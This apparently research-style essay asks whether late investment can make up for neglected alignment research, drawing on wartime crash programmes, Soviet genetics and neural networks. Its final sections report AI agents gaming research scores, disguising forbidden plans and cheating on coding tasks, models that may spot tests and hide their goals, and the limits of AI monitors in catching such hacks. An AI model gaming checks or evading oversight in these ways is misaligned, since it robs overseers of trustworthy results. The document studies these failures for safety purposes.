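Penicillin production was a crash programme that began late. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, and by 1941 a team in Oxford had purified it and shown that it could treat infections, but no one could make enough. Sampat (2022) reports in *Second World War and the direction of medical innovation* that the United States did not have enough to treat a single patient in the summer of 1941, but had enough for the Allied forces and some civilians by the Normandy landings in June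 1944.

Government scientists improved the fermentation process. Officials persuaded drug companies to join in, circulated technical results and helped build factories. The officials wrote to 175 potential producers and worked with 20. Companies shared less information than officials wanted. At an early meeting, three of the four main firms would not commit to pooling information, and the fourth, Merck, worried about antitrust law. The coordinator of the production programme later said that a free exchange of information would have made it faster.

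Success was easy to measure because researchers could see whether a new process raised the yield of penicillin, and patients with serious infections often improved within days. With late funding, researchers solved the production problem in about three years. That was too late for people who had died of treatable infections during the 1930s, when hardly anyone was working on the drug.

The malaria programme shows more clearly what a little earlier research might have saved. Japan controlled most of the world's quinine, so the government tested over 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute. The army ended up using atabrine, a German drug that American companies had sold since the early 1930s. Many people had thought it too toxic until wartime studies found it fairly safe and worked out the right dose. Sampat quotes a historian who thought the quinine shortage would have caused no concern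 if people had known in 1941 what they knew about atabrine in 1944. A few careful studies before the war could have replaced much of the search. But the search also identified chloroquine, which came too late for the war but became a major treatment afterwards.

The atomic bomb required far more new engineering. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that it might sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1940, two physicists in Britain calculated that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The OSRD directed American fission research until the army took over in 1943 (Gross and Sampat, 2020, *Organizing Crisis Innovation*). The project cost about $2 billion at the time, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and tested its first bomb in July 1945.

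Nobody knew at first which method could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, so the US government paid for several at once. The Manhattan Project ended up using three in sequence. It also produced plutonium in reactors, and when the first plutonium bomb design proved unworkable in 1944, the scientists switched to another and had it ready within about a year. They trusted the physics of the uranium bomb enough to use it without a full test.

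Nuclear fission had been discovered less than four years before the Manhattan Project began. So a crash programme doesn't always need decades of earlier work, provided that people understand the main principle. Understanding the principle was not enough for Germany, which had many good physicists but decided in 1942 not to fund an industrial effort and never built a working reactor.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that wartime research also helped to create technology centres across the United States, with effects on business creation and jobs that lasted until at least the 1970s. In medicine, the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* estimates that the wartime effort increased research in the long run by about 60% for new subjects and just under 20% for existing ones.

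These effects lasted much longer than those of the targeted NIH grants that Myers studied, which faded after four to five years. One reason may be that wartime programmes left behind new tools, factories and working relationships. Officials may also have picked subjects that were about to grow anyway. Research on antimalarial drugs, however, rose sharply during the war and then fell back. A lasting increase in capacity is valuable to an alignment funder only if the field still has time to use it.

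### Money without the intended result

Researchers identified HIV as the cause of AIDS in 1983 and 1984, and the US health secretary said in 1984 that a vaccine might be ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later, there is still no effective vaccine, even though funders spent more than $800 million a year on the search from the mid-2000s to the late 2010s.

HIV vaccine researchers mainly lacked a successful immune response to copy. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover, which shows that the immune system can defeat the virus. Almost nobody clears HIV on their own, so researchers did not know what immune response a vaccine should produce. HIV also mutates very quickly and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects, often before the body has mounted a defence.

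Testing was slow as well. The most promising trial, in Thailand, followed about 16,000 people and reported in 2009, six years after it began. Researchers had 125 infections to analyse, fewer than Pfizer collected in a few months, and infections were 31% less common among those who had received the vaccine. Researchers adapted the vaccine for a large trial in South Africa, but stopped giving it in 2020 because it did not work. Other designs failed in trials that ended in 2007, 2021 and 2023. Researchers learned something from each failure, but often only after several years.

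The wider effort against HIV achieved a great deal. From 1996, combination drug treatment turned a usually fatal infection into a manageable condition. *A Window of Opportunity* quotes Jim Yong Kim, a former president of the World Bank, as saying that HIV was the only one of the three major infectious killers with "really good drugs", because rich countries provided a market. Drugs can also prevent infection. In a 2024 trial, none of the 2,134 women given a twice-yearly injection caught HIV. Even the vaccine research helped elsewhere, as its trial network was later used to test COVID-19 vaccines.

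The American cancer programme had an even broader goal. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after a campaign whose supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from about $230 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. But the age-adjusted death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991.

Scientists in 1971 knew of some effective treatments but had not identified the genes whose mutations drive most cancers. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In 1976, researchers took an important step by tracing a cancer gene in a chicken virus to a normal gene in healthy cells. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by one cancer-causing gene, reached patients in 2001. Cancer also turned out to be many diseases,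 so a treatment for one often did nothing for another.

One of the programme's methods was to screen large numbers of compounds for cancer drugs. Sampat notes that the wartime search for malaria drugs served as a model for this research. Screening can find useful drugs even when nobody understands the disease, and it did find some. But it could not replace knowledge of what made cells cancerous, and doctors often needed years to learn whether a treatment prolonged lives.

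The programme still paid for much of the research that supplied this knowledge. Cancer death rates have fallen by about a third since 1991, thanks to better treatment, earlier detection and a decline in smoking. The programme failed as a crash programme because it did not deliver a cure by the hoped-for date, but the money spent on research was not wasted.

### What separates the successes from the failures

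The table includes the wartime attempt to make penicillin chemically, which ran alongside the production of natural penicillin from mould.

| Programme | Knowledge at the start | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | mRNA, delivery method and target | Infections, within months | Authorised in under 11 months |
| Natural penicillin | A purified drug that worked | Yield, and recovery within days | Mass production in about 3 years |
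| Atomic bomb | Fission and the likely chain reaction | An explosion | Working bomb 6½ years after fission's discovery |
| Synthetic penicillin | The drug, but not its exact structure | Comparison with the natural drug | No usable process during the war |
| HIV vaccine | The virus, but no protective response to copy | Infections, over years | No effective vaccine after 4 decades |
| US cancer programme | Some treatments, few genetic causes | Often survival, over years | Large gains, but no general cure |

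In the successful programmes, people knew the main principles, could tell fairly quickly whether something worked and could try several approaches side by side. With only six cases, it is hard to say how much each condition matters, because the successes had all three. In the unsuccessful effort to synthesise penicillin, success was easy to test and nine companies, two universities and a government laboratory took part, but they did not know the molecule's structure for most of the war. This suggests that quick tests and parallel attempts cannot always make up for missing knowledge, although the success of natural penicillin also made the work less urgent.

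A simple calculation shows why parallel attempts are less useful when the principles are unknown. Let $k$ be the chance that existing knowledge is good enough for any approach to work. If it is, each of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success is

$$P = k\left[1-(1-p)^n\right]$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If $k$ is 90%, ten attempts give an 80% chance of success and a hundred give 90%. If $k$ is 20%, ten attempts give 18% and a hundred give only 20%. Once a funder has paid for ten attempts, most of the remaining chance of failure comes from missing knowledge, and further attempts of the same kind do little to supply it.

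Famous crash programmes may give a misleading picture, since people remember the ones that worked. Gross and Sampat ask whether there are failed crisis programmes that could offer lessons. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), they also agree with earlier work that the Manhattan Project may be a suitable model only for particular kinds of problem.

A better check is to look at everything one organisation funded. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) examines the roughly 570 contracts of the OSRD's medical committee and describes the committee's wartime record as mixed. The committee cost about $400 million in today's money, so it was cheap even with its failures. All its projects were urgent wartime work, so differences in their results are easier to connect to the science. According to Sampat, vaccine projects went well for several viruses that researchers had isolated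 and learned to grow before the war. Two years after the committee began its work on influenza, the United States could make 10 million doses of a vaccine. Work on anthrax, where earlier basic research was lacking, did not meet wartime needs.

The penicillin case supports this pattern but also shows that the pattern is hard to use in advance. The committee thought chemical synthesis was the surer way to mass-produce the drug and put more research money into it than into the natural process. Its members knew the subject well but favoured the wrong method, so their decision to support both was more useful than their forecast.

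Selection can also hide programmes that would have worked with funding. *Why is repositioning public health innovation towards a social paradigm necessary?* notes that 43 years passed between the discovery of the Ebola virus and the authorisation of the first vaccine. A candidate had protected monkeys by 2005, but it made little progress until the West African epidemic that began in 2013 brought money and urgency. A trial in Guinea then showed strong protection within months. Late funding worked well scientifically, but the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

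### Which group alignment resembles

On an optimistic reading, alignment now looks like vaccine research in January 2020. Researchers have language models to study, methods for changing their behaviour and ways to compare many variants at once. If a model tends to flatter users, researchers can often test a proposed fix within days. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports progress on ten known problems of this sort. A large late investment could probably get a lot of this work done quickly if it came with enough compute and competent supervisors.

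On a pessimistic reading, alignment resembles the search for an HIV vaccine. Nobody has an example of a safely aligned system much smarter than people, so researchers don't know what to reproduce. Developers also keep changing the systems, and a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. Tests may be unreliable too, because a model, unlike a virus, may behave differently when it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that hides its goals could pass a behavioural test, and running more such tests might only increase false confidence.

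Both readings are plausible because they emphasise different parts of the problem. Correcting known faults in current models resembles the successful programmes, while ensuring that a much more capable system has no hidden goals resembles the HIV and cancer efforts. How much the first kind of work would help depends largely on how closely future systems resemble present ones.

A late programme might also reduce the danger without solving alignment. HIV drugs have prevented many deaths without a vaccine, and monitoring or restricting AI systems might likewise prevent harm. But people with HIV have to keep taking the drugs, and developers would have to keep these protections working as their systems became more capable.

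## Fields that resumed after years of neglect

Most of these crash programmes funded sciences that were already functioning. Alignment may be more like fields that lost years of research and then resumed. Politics or war interrupted several such fields. These are better evidence than fields that declined because their ideas had stopped working, since fields of that kind might have recovered slowly anyway.

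### Lost scientists and lost buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some departments lost nobody, while others lost many of their best people. Göttingen, for example, lost the physicist Max Born and the mathematician Emmy Noether. Allied bombing then destroyed university buildings during the Second World War, and this damage was also very uneven.

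Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, treated the dismissals and the bombing as natural experiments. It is usually hard to tell whether good staff and equipment make a department productive, because productive departments also attract staff and money. But a department's performance did not determine whom the government dismissed or what the bombers targeted, so Waldinger could compare departments that lost a lot with those that lost little.

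Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run (a standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ). Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost half a century after the dismissals.

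The loss of people did lasting damage partly because leading scientists attract other good scientists and train doctoral students. Waldinger's other research suggests that they do not make colleagues in their department more productive, so the damage probably came mainly through later hiring and training.

The results may exaggerate how much a whole field suffers, because researchers lost to one institution can still work at another. A good physicist who avoided a weakened department could join a stronger one, and many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad. Jan Leike likewise continued his alignment research at Anthropic after he left OpenAI.

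If the same pattern holds in alignment, a shortage of chips should be easier to repair late than a shortage of experienced researchers. But Waldinger's evidence comes from physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in the mid-twentieth century, and mathematicians can do a lot of their work without a building. Alignment research depends more heavily on compute, so a lack of equipment may do more damage there than it did in the departments he studied.

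### Working without the latest results

During the First World War, many scientists kept their posts but lost access to much of the world's best research. This continued after the war because Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its allies until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures how this affected science on both sides.

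The split between scientists on opposing sides of the war slowed the flow of knowledge. Stamps in the Harvard library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days from publication to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. Citations to recent research from the other side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. The main cause was probably that scientists had not seen the newer papers. They continued to cite the other side's prewar work, and political hostility would presumably have reduced those citations too.

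The study then followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. It compared those in fields that had relied on leading research from what became the enemy side with those in fields that had relied mostly on research from their own country. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the other side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if their output had changed in line with biologists'. For Italian physicists, who had relied even more on the other side, the implied fall was 55% relative to a field that had relied only on leading research from home.

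Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign papers lost about twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. The war disrupted science in other ways, but the results were similar when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and when they allowed for differences in war deaths.

Access recovered much faster than output. By 1927 the chemistry journal was arriving at Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, and by 1930 the titles of papers from the two sides were about as similar as they had been in 1914. But the scientists who had been cut off still published less relative to others in 1930, when the data end. The gap might have closed a few years later. The study also followed only scientists who already had posts in 1914, so it may have missed a recovery among younger ones.

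Researchers may not return to full productivity once a shortage ends. In the research production function, a scientist with a given stock of knowledge is equally productive whether they acquired it last week or ten years ago. In practice, someone who spent a decade on less promising questions may have chosen the wrong methods, trained students in them and missed the chance to start something better.

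### Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics lost people and foreign contacts at the same time. Soyfer (2001) describes many important discoveries in the period before the ban on genetics. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with no higher scientific education, rejected genetics and promised quick improvements in farming. His main opponent, the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, lost his position as head of the agricultural academy in 1935 and later died in prison.

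Biologists could still teach genetics and criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when his ideas became official doctrine at an academy meeting that Stalin personally directed. Over the whole campaign, more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or went to prison. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* describes how the attack spread in 1950 to physiology, cytology (the study of cells) and microbiology. The universities, which trained new researchers, lost a larger share of their staff than the Academy of Sciences did, because the Academy's president publicly endorsed Lysenko and in return could handle its purge himself.

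About 300 scientists signed a letter against Lysenko's dominance in 1955, but geneticists could not teach and work openly again until Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, fell from power in 1964. Some resumed their work earlier because physicists, whom the government needed for nuclear weapons, gave them places in physics institutes under the cover of nuclear research.

Foreign research made up for much of the lost time. While Lysenko was in charge, scientists abroad worked out the structure of DNA and began to decipher the genetic code, and Soviet researchers didn't have to repeat those discoveries. Lysenko's followers had denied the authority of Western genetics altogether (Krementsov 1996), so the obstacle to using it was mainly political. Once that obstacle was gone, anyone with the right training and access to the journals could learn the results.

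The field was short of trained people. Someone who entered university at 18 in the autumn of 1948 was 34 by the time the ban ended. Except for those who had learned genetics privately or in one of the sheltered laboratories, almost nobody that age or younger could supervise genetics students. Borinskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Lysenkoism against Genetics*, list the broken link between generations among the losses, along with the damage to agriculture and molecular biology.

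Rebuilding was uneven. According to *Science Under Political Change*, a history of Russian genetics in the 1960s, the universities in Leningrad and Novosibirsk did much to train new geneticists, while many other biology departments struggled to reorganise. Open discussion of what had happened took much longer. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports that the authorities did not allow criticism of these events until around 1990. They put the biologist Zhores Medvedev in a psychiatric hospital after his history of the affair appeared abroad.

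The size of the lasting gap is uncertain. Pendlebury's *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science*, from the last years of the Soviet Union, identified physics as the country's leading science. That is consistent with a lasting loss in biology, but physics had also received decades of military funding, and Soviet researchers in general complained of poor equipment. Citations are a doubtful measure too, because Western scientists overlooked some good Soviet work. When Soviet scientists moved to the United States, citations to papers they had written at home rose compared with citations to similar papers by colleagues who stayed. Migrants in the life sciences and chemistry seem to have spread more new ideas in this way than physicists and mathematicians did.

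Poland had a shorter interruption. The geneticist Wacław Gajewski opposed Lysenko's doctrine in 1948, and the authorities kept him away from students but let him continue his research. After the political thaw of 1956, he became one of the founders of the country's postwar genetics. One case can't show how much Polish genetics lost in those eight years, but it suggests that a field can restart much more easily if a few researchers have stayed active.

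### Neural networks

Neural networks are computer programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but for much of AI's history most researchers thought neural networks had little future.

Frank Rosenblatt attracted a lot of attention in 1958 with an early neural network called the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn some basic tasks, and interest fell. It rose again in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had moved on to methods that were easier to train and had a clearer mathematical basis.

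Small groups kept working on neural networks. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and banks used them to process cheques. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland worked on networks with a form of memory. In 2004 a Canadian research institute began funding a small programme under Hinton that brought together people who still believed in the approach.

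The turning point was a 2012 contest to label photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network they had trained on about 1.2 million images. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses in 15.3% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. Within about two years, almost all the leading entrants were using neural networks.

The network closely resembled LeCun's designs from the late 1980s. Most of what had been missing came from outside the field: photographs from the internet and processors from makers of video-game hardware. Krizhevsky trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards, using roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. A good workstation of the late 1990s, at perhaps 100 million operations a second, would have needed about 150 years.

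Steady funding in the 1990s might therefore have brought this success forward by only a few years, which supports the argument for waiting. The fastest supercomputer of 1998 could have done the arithmetic in about a week, but nobody had collected the images, and few people would have used a national laboratory's machine for an unfashionable idea.

It's harder to say how much the revival depended on the people who had persisted. All three members of the winning team came from Hinton's laboratory, and their network used ideas that his circle had developed. But several people had independently invented versions of backpropagation, the earliest by 1970, and Schmidhuber's group had already used graphics cards to win a 2011 contest on recognising traffic signs. If Hinton had given up, someone else would probably have had a similar success within a few years. Still, both groups had worked on neural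 networks through the unpopular years, so the 2011 result doesn't show what would have happened if everyone had stopped.

Persistence also looks wiser in this case because we know it succeeded. Small groups have studied cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature, since 1989, and nobody has produced a result that others can reliably repeat. A funder who supports every unpopular field will mostly pay for failures, though keeping a field going can be cheap.

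### Copying and discovering

A field that falls behind can copy what others have found as well as make its own discoveries. A simple model of this is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R + c\,(F - A)$$

Here $A$ is the field's knowledge in one country or organisation, and $F$ is the most advanced knowledge anywhere. The country or organisation adds $R$ to its knowledge each year through its own research, and can close a share $c$ of the gap between $A$ and $F$ each year by copying.

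Suppose $c$ is 0.2 and nobody makes new discoveries. Copying closes half the gap in about 3.5 years and 90% of it in about 11.5. If the leaders keep advancing by one unit a year and the latecomer only copies, it ends up permanently five units behind, or five years of the leaders' progress. To catch up completely, it must do as much original research as they do.

How quickly a field can copy results from elsewhere depends on its people. Soviet geneticists could get foreign results from journals after 1964, but few people had the training to use them. Scientists on both sides of the wartime split were trained but could not get each other's journals. The weakened departments Waldinger studied could read the same papers as everyone else and still fell behind, probably because publications do not replace the people who decide what to work on next.

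In all of these cases, people elsewhere preserved the knowledge. Émigrés and other universities did so for the German departments, foreign geneticists for the Soviet Union, and each side in the First World War could return to the other's results. Even with this help, recovery often took decades or was incomplete.

If a field has been neglected everywhere, $F$ is no higher than $A$. People then have nothing more advanced to learn from, so the copying term is zero however fast they can learn. All further knowledge has to come from $R$, which is fully subject to crowding, serial work and the shortage of supervisors.

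A company that has neglected alignment can copy its competitors' published methods or hire their staff, and a country that starts late can do the same. The field as a whole mostly cannot catch up this way, because no country has a mature science of alignment that the rest of the world has overlooked. A company's quick recovery would therefore be weak evidence that the whole field could recover as quickly.

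Neural network research is the case most like alignment, because it was out of favour almost everywhere. It also gives the best grounds for optimism, since a few small groups preserved enough of the field for thousands of others to build on. But those newcomers could measure their progress against a shared set of labelled photographs. Alignment has no comparable test for whether a very capable model has hidden goals, so many researchers arriving at once may find it much harder to tell which of the surviving ideas are worth pursuing.

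### What alignment can borrow

Even if nobody has solved alignment itself, people in other fields have solved parts of related problems. Machine learning is the most obvious source. Alignment researchers already use its training methods, software and models, which they did not have to develop themselves.

Some ideas useful to alignment come from more distant fields. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed how to describe natural images as combinations of a few elements from a large set, as a possible explanation of how the visual system works. The neglect of alignment did not slow their work, and interpretability researchers have since used a similar method to break the activity inside language models into parts that people can often recognise, such as a particular place or a kind of programming error.

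Computer security researchers have spent decades studying how to safely run programs that may be hostile. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, the problem of stopping a program from leaking the information it handles. Security engineers also give each program only the access it needs and hire people to attack their own systems. Developers can apply these methods to AI agents without waiting for a theory of alignment. The methods are less useful against an agent that finds weaknesses its designers did not know about, and they limit what a model can do without changing its goals.

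Evaluation teams can already use a statistical rule for drawing conclusions from tests in which nothing went wrong. If a model passes all of $n$ independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, so 3,000 clean tests would put it below roughly 0.1%. But the rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true of a model that can recognise a test.

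## AI systems as late research labour

Many obstacles to late investment come from the limits of human researchers. People take years to train, a supervisor can teach only a few at a time, and most work only part of the day. AI agents do not have these limits. A company with one agent that does useful alignment research can run a thousand copies the same day if it has enough chips.

With $\lambda$ at 0.75, the field needs 635 people from the first day to do 20 years of work in five. If agents could do a researcher's whole job, a funder could start 635 of them at once. Because an agent can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, about 150 agents would supply as many hours as 635 people.

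Agents might shorten serial work too. Suppose each step in a line of research takes a day of computing, then a week for someone to interpret the result and plan the next experiment. If an agent could do both in an hour, the step would take about one day instead of eight.

The strongest argument that late investment can make up for neglect is that AI systems could do alignment research. OpenAI's Superalignment team relied on this argument in 2023, when no model could do the work. By 2026 researchers could start to test it.

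### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI system that is smarter than its supervisors. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

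$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score after weak teaching} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{strong model's best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

A result of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each copy had its own workspace, could share findings and code with the others, and could send ideas to a server that returned a score. Together they recovered 97% in about 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000.

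If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, their time would have cost about $17,000. On those assumptions, the agents achieved far more for a similar amount of money. But the researchers were only tuning known methods to set a baseline, and nobody knows what they would have found in 800 hours.

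Crowding also affected the agents. Anthropic gave each one a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans. Copies of one model may therefore duplicate each other's work even more than people do, but in this case the problem took little effort to remedy.

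The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks using two small models. When Anthropic applied the best method to new kinds of task, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that such methods cannot work at scale. Still, the result is a warning that agents may exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

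Some agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, an agent found it could run the code and see whether it worked. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. It also stressed that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, because success could be measured by a single number. Most alignment problems have no such number, and Anthropic suggested that the main bottleneck could shift from coming up with ideas to checking results.

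### Ten alignment failures

Other projects used agents to repair specific faults in models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that starts from one example of unwanted behaviour, generates similar cases and trains the model on them. The agent cut one model's rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 68% to 42% on an outside benchmark. It achieved much less with a second model, which lost other skills so easily that the agent had to use 85% of its training budget on ordinary data to prevent this.

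*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any results, and submit its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

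The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent scored zero unless it improved every benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for every failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced almost all the failures in audits by Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. This is much better evidence of a real change in behaviour than a high score on the original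 benchmarks.

The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the study reported the best. Some of the agents' lead therefore comes from selecting the highest of many noisy scores.

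In the deception results, the agents' advantage over humans depends heavily on whether average or best results are compared. Agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the average human proposal closed 20%. But Anthropic also reported that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, so on problems like these, a late programme may not need many experienced people to suggest methods.

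In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a production model, the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri had been an independent test for the small models, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score. The result covers only the ten failures and does not show how the model would behave in a different kind of audit.

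Accounts of the study differ in how impressive they make it look. The paper version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which omits the word "reliably". It describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, compared with "preserving" in the blog version and "without degrading capabilities" in Anthropic's summary. The paper's wording is more accurate, because scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods passed the study's check because it could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single fall could be due to chance, but a fall in all ten methods probably is not.

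The figures for the production test differ too. Anthropic's summary gives just over 2,000 training examples and an efficiency gain of roughly 15,000 times over its production procedure. The full report gives about 2,400 examples and compares this with two published training pipelines that used about 300,000 and 1.4 million human preference comparisons, or roughly 125 and 580 times as many. The two claims don't contradict each other because they use different baselines, but outsiders can check only the smaller one.

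### What stays slow

The August study went quickly because each experiment took half an hour. Five agents tried about 150 methods in two days, or about 30 each. If each trial had taken three days, an agent running 30 in sequence would have needed three months.

Studying the more serious problems may require long trials. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see a failure reliably. Their proposed remedies include training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run fewer bad ones. Some experiments would also need a lot of compute. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, imagines researchers finding that ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, produces models with hidden goals. They would then have to repeat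 that stage in different ways to find a safe version.

Human checking is slow and expensive compared with agents' work. Each agent in the August study cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training. Five agents worked for 48 hours and produced 150 methods, so the labour for each method cost about $6.40. Having a human expert review each method for an hour, at $150 an hour, would cost about 23 times as much. People can save time by reviewing only the best methods, but then they rely on an automated score to choose them.

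AI monitors can take over some of the checking. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

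Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested how well monitors locate cheating in records of AI research. They collected 169 records, each containing at least one hack. The typical record was over a million characters long and listed 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. They scored monitors from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored 65.

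This test was harder than deciding whether an agent had cheated, because a monitor had to identify the exact commands. Li and colleagues also planted the hacks in 128 of the records, since agents rarely cheated when their instructions forbade it. The score therefore doesn't imply that monitors miss a third of real cheating, but it does suggest that people cannot yet leave the checking to AI systems, even for cheating as clearly defined as tampering with a score.

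### Errors that nobody notices

A more worrying possibility is that agents do their best and still produce research that is wrong in ways nobody notices. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They worry that a company could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe and release it. They set aside deliberate sabotage by agents and cases in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution.

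The argument starts from the purpose of alignment research, which is to give developers an overall estimate, before they release a model, of how likely it is to be scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Developers cannot safely test this by giving a very powerful model the chance to cause a disaster, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the real danger from the results.

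Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging them. Training agents by rewarding research that looks right to people will tend to leave the mistakes that people overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

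Combining many studies creates another problem, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten studies has a 30% chance of missing this. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that hides the danger. The chance that they all miss it is then slightly over 10%. Every study could be careful and accurate on its own terms, and the company would be far too confident if it treated them as independent.

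Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one AI model also share its training and many of its habits, so they may repeat the same errors. Automated research could also produce so many papers that reviewers have less time for each and more trouble tracing the links between them. Other sciences often correct such errors through later experiments, but in alignment the first clear sign of an error might come from a dangerous system already in use.

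Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but they would still need a way to tell whether it had. They could also use scalable oversight methods, such as debate, in which AI systems help people check difficult work, for instance by breaking it into smaller questions. These methods usually assume that the answers are easy to combine, which is not true if the evidence is correlated.

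The argument shows how automated research could fail, but not how often it would. Bowkis and colleagues point to errors by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. People caught those errors, so the figure is weak evidence about the rate of errors that escape notice. Researchers could measure that rate by planting mistakes in a body of research and counting how many the reviewers find, and Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of this test.

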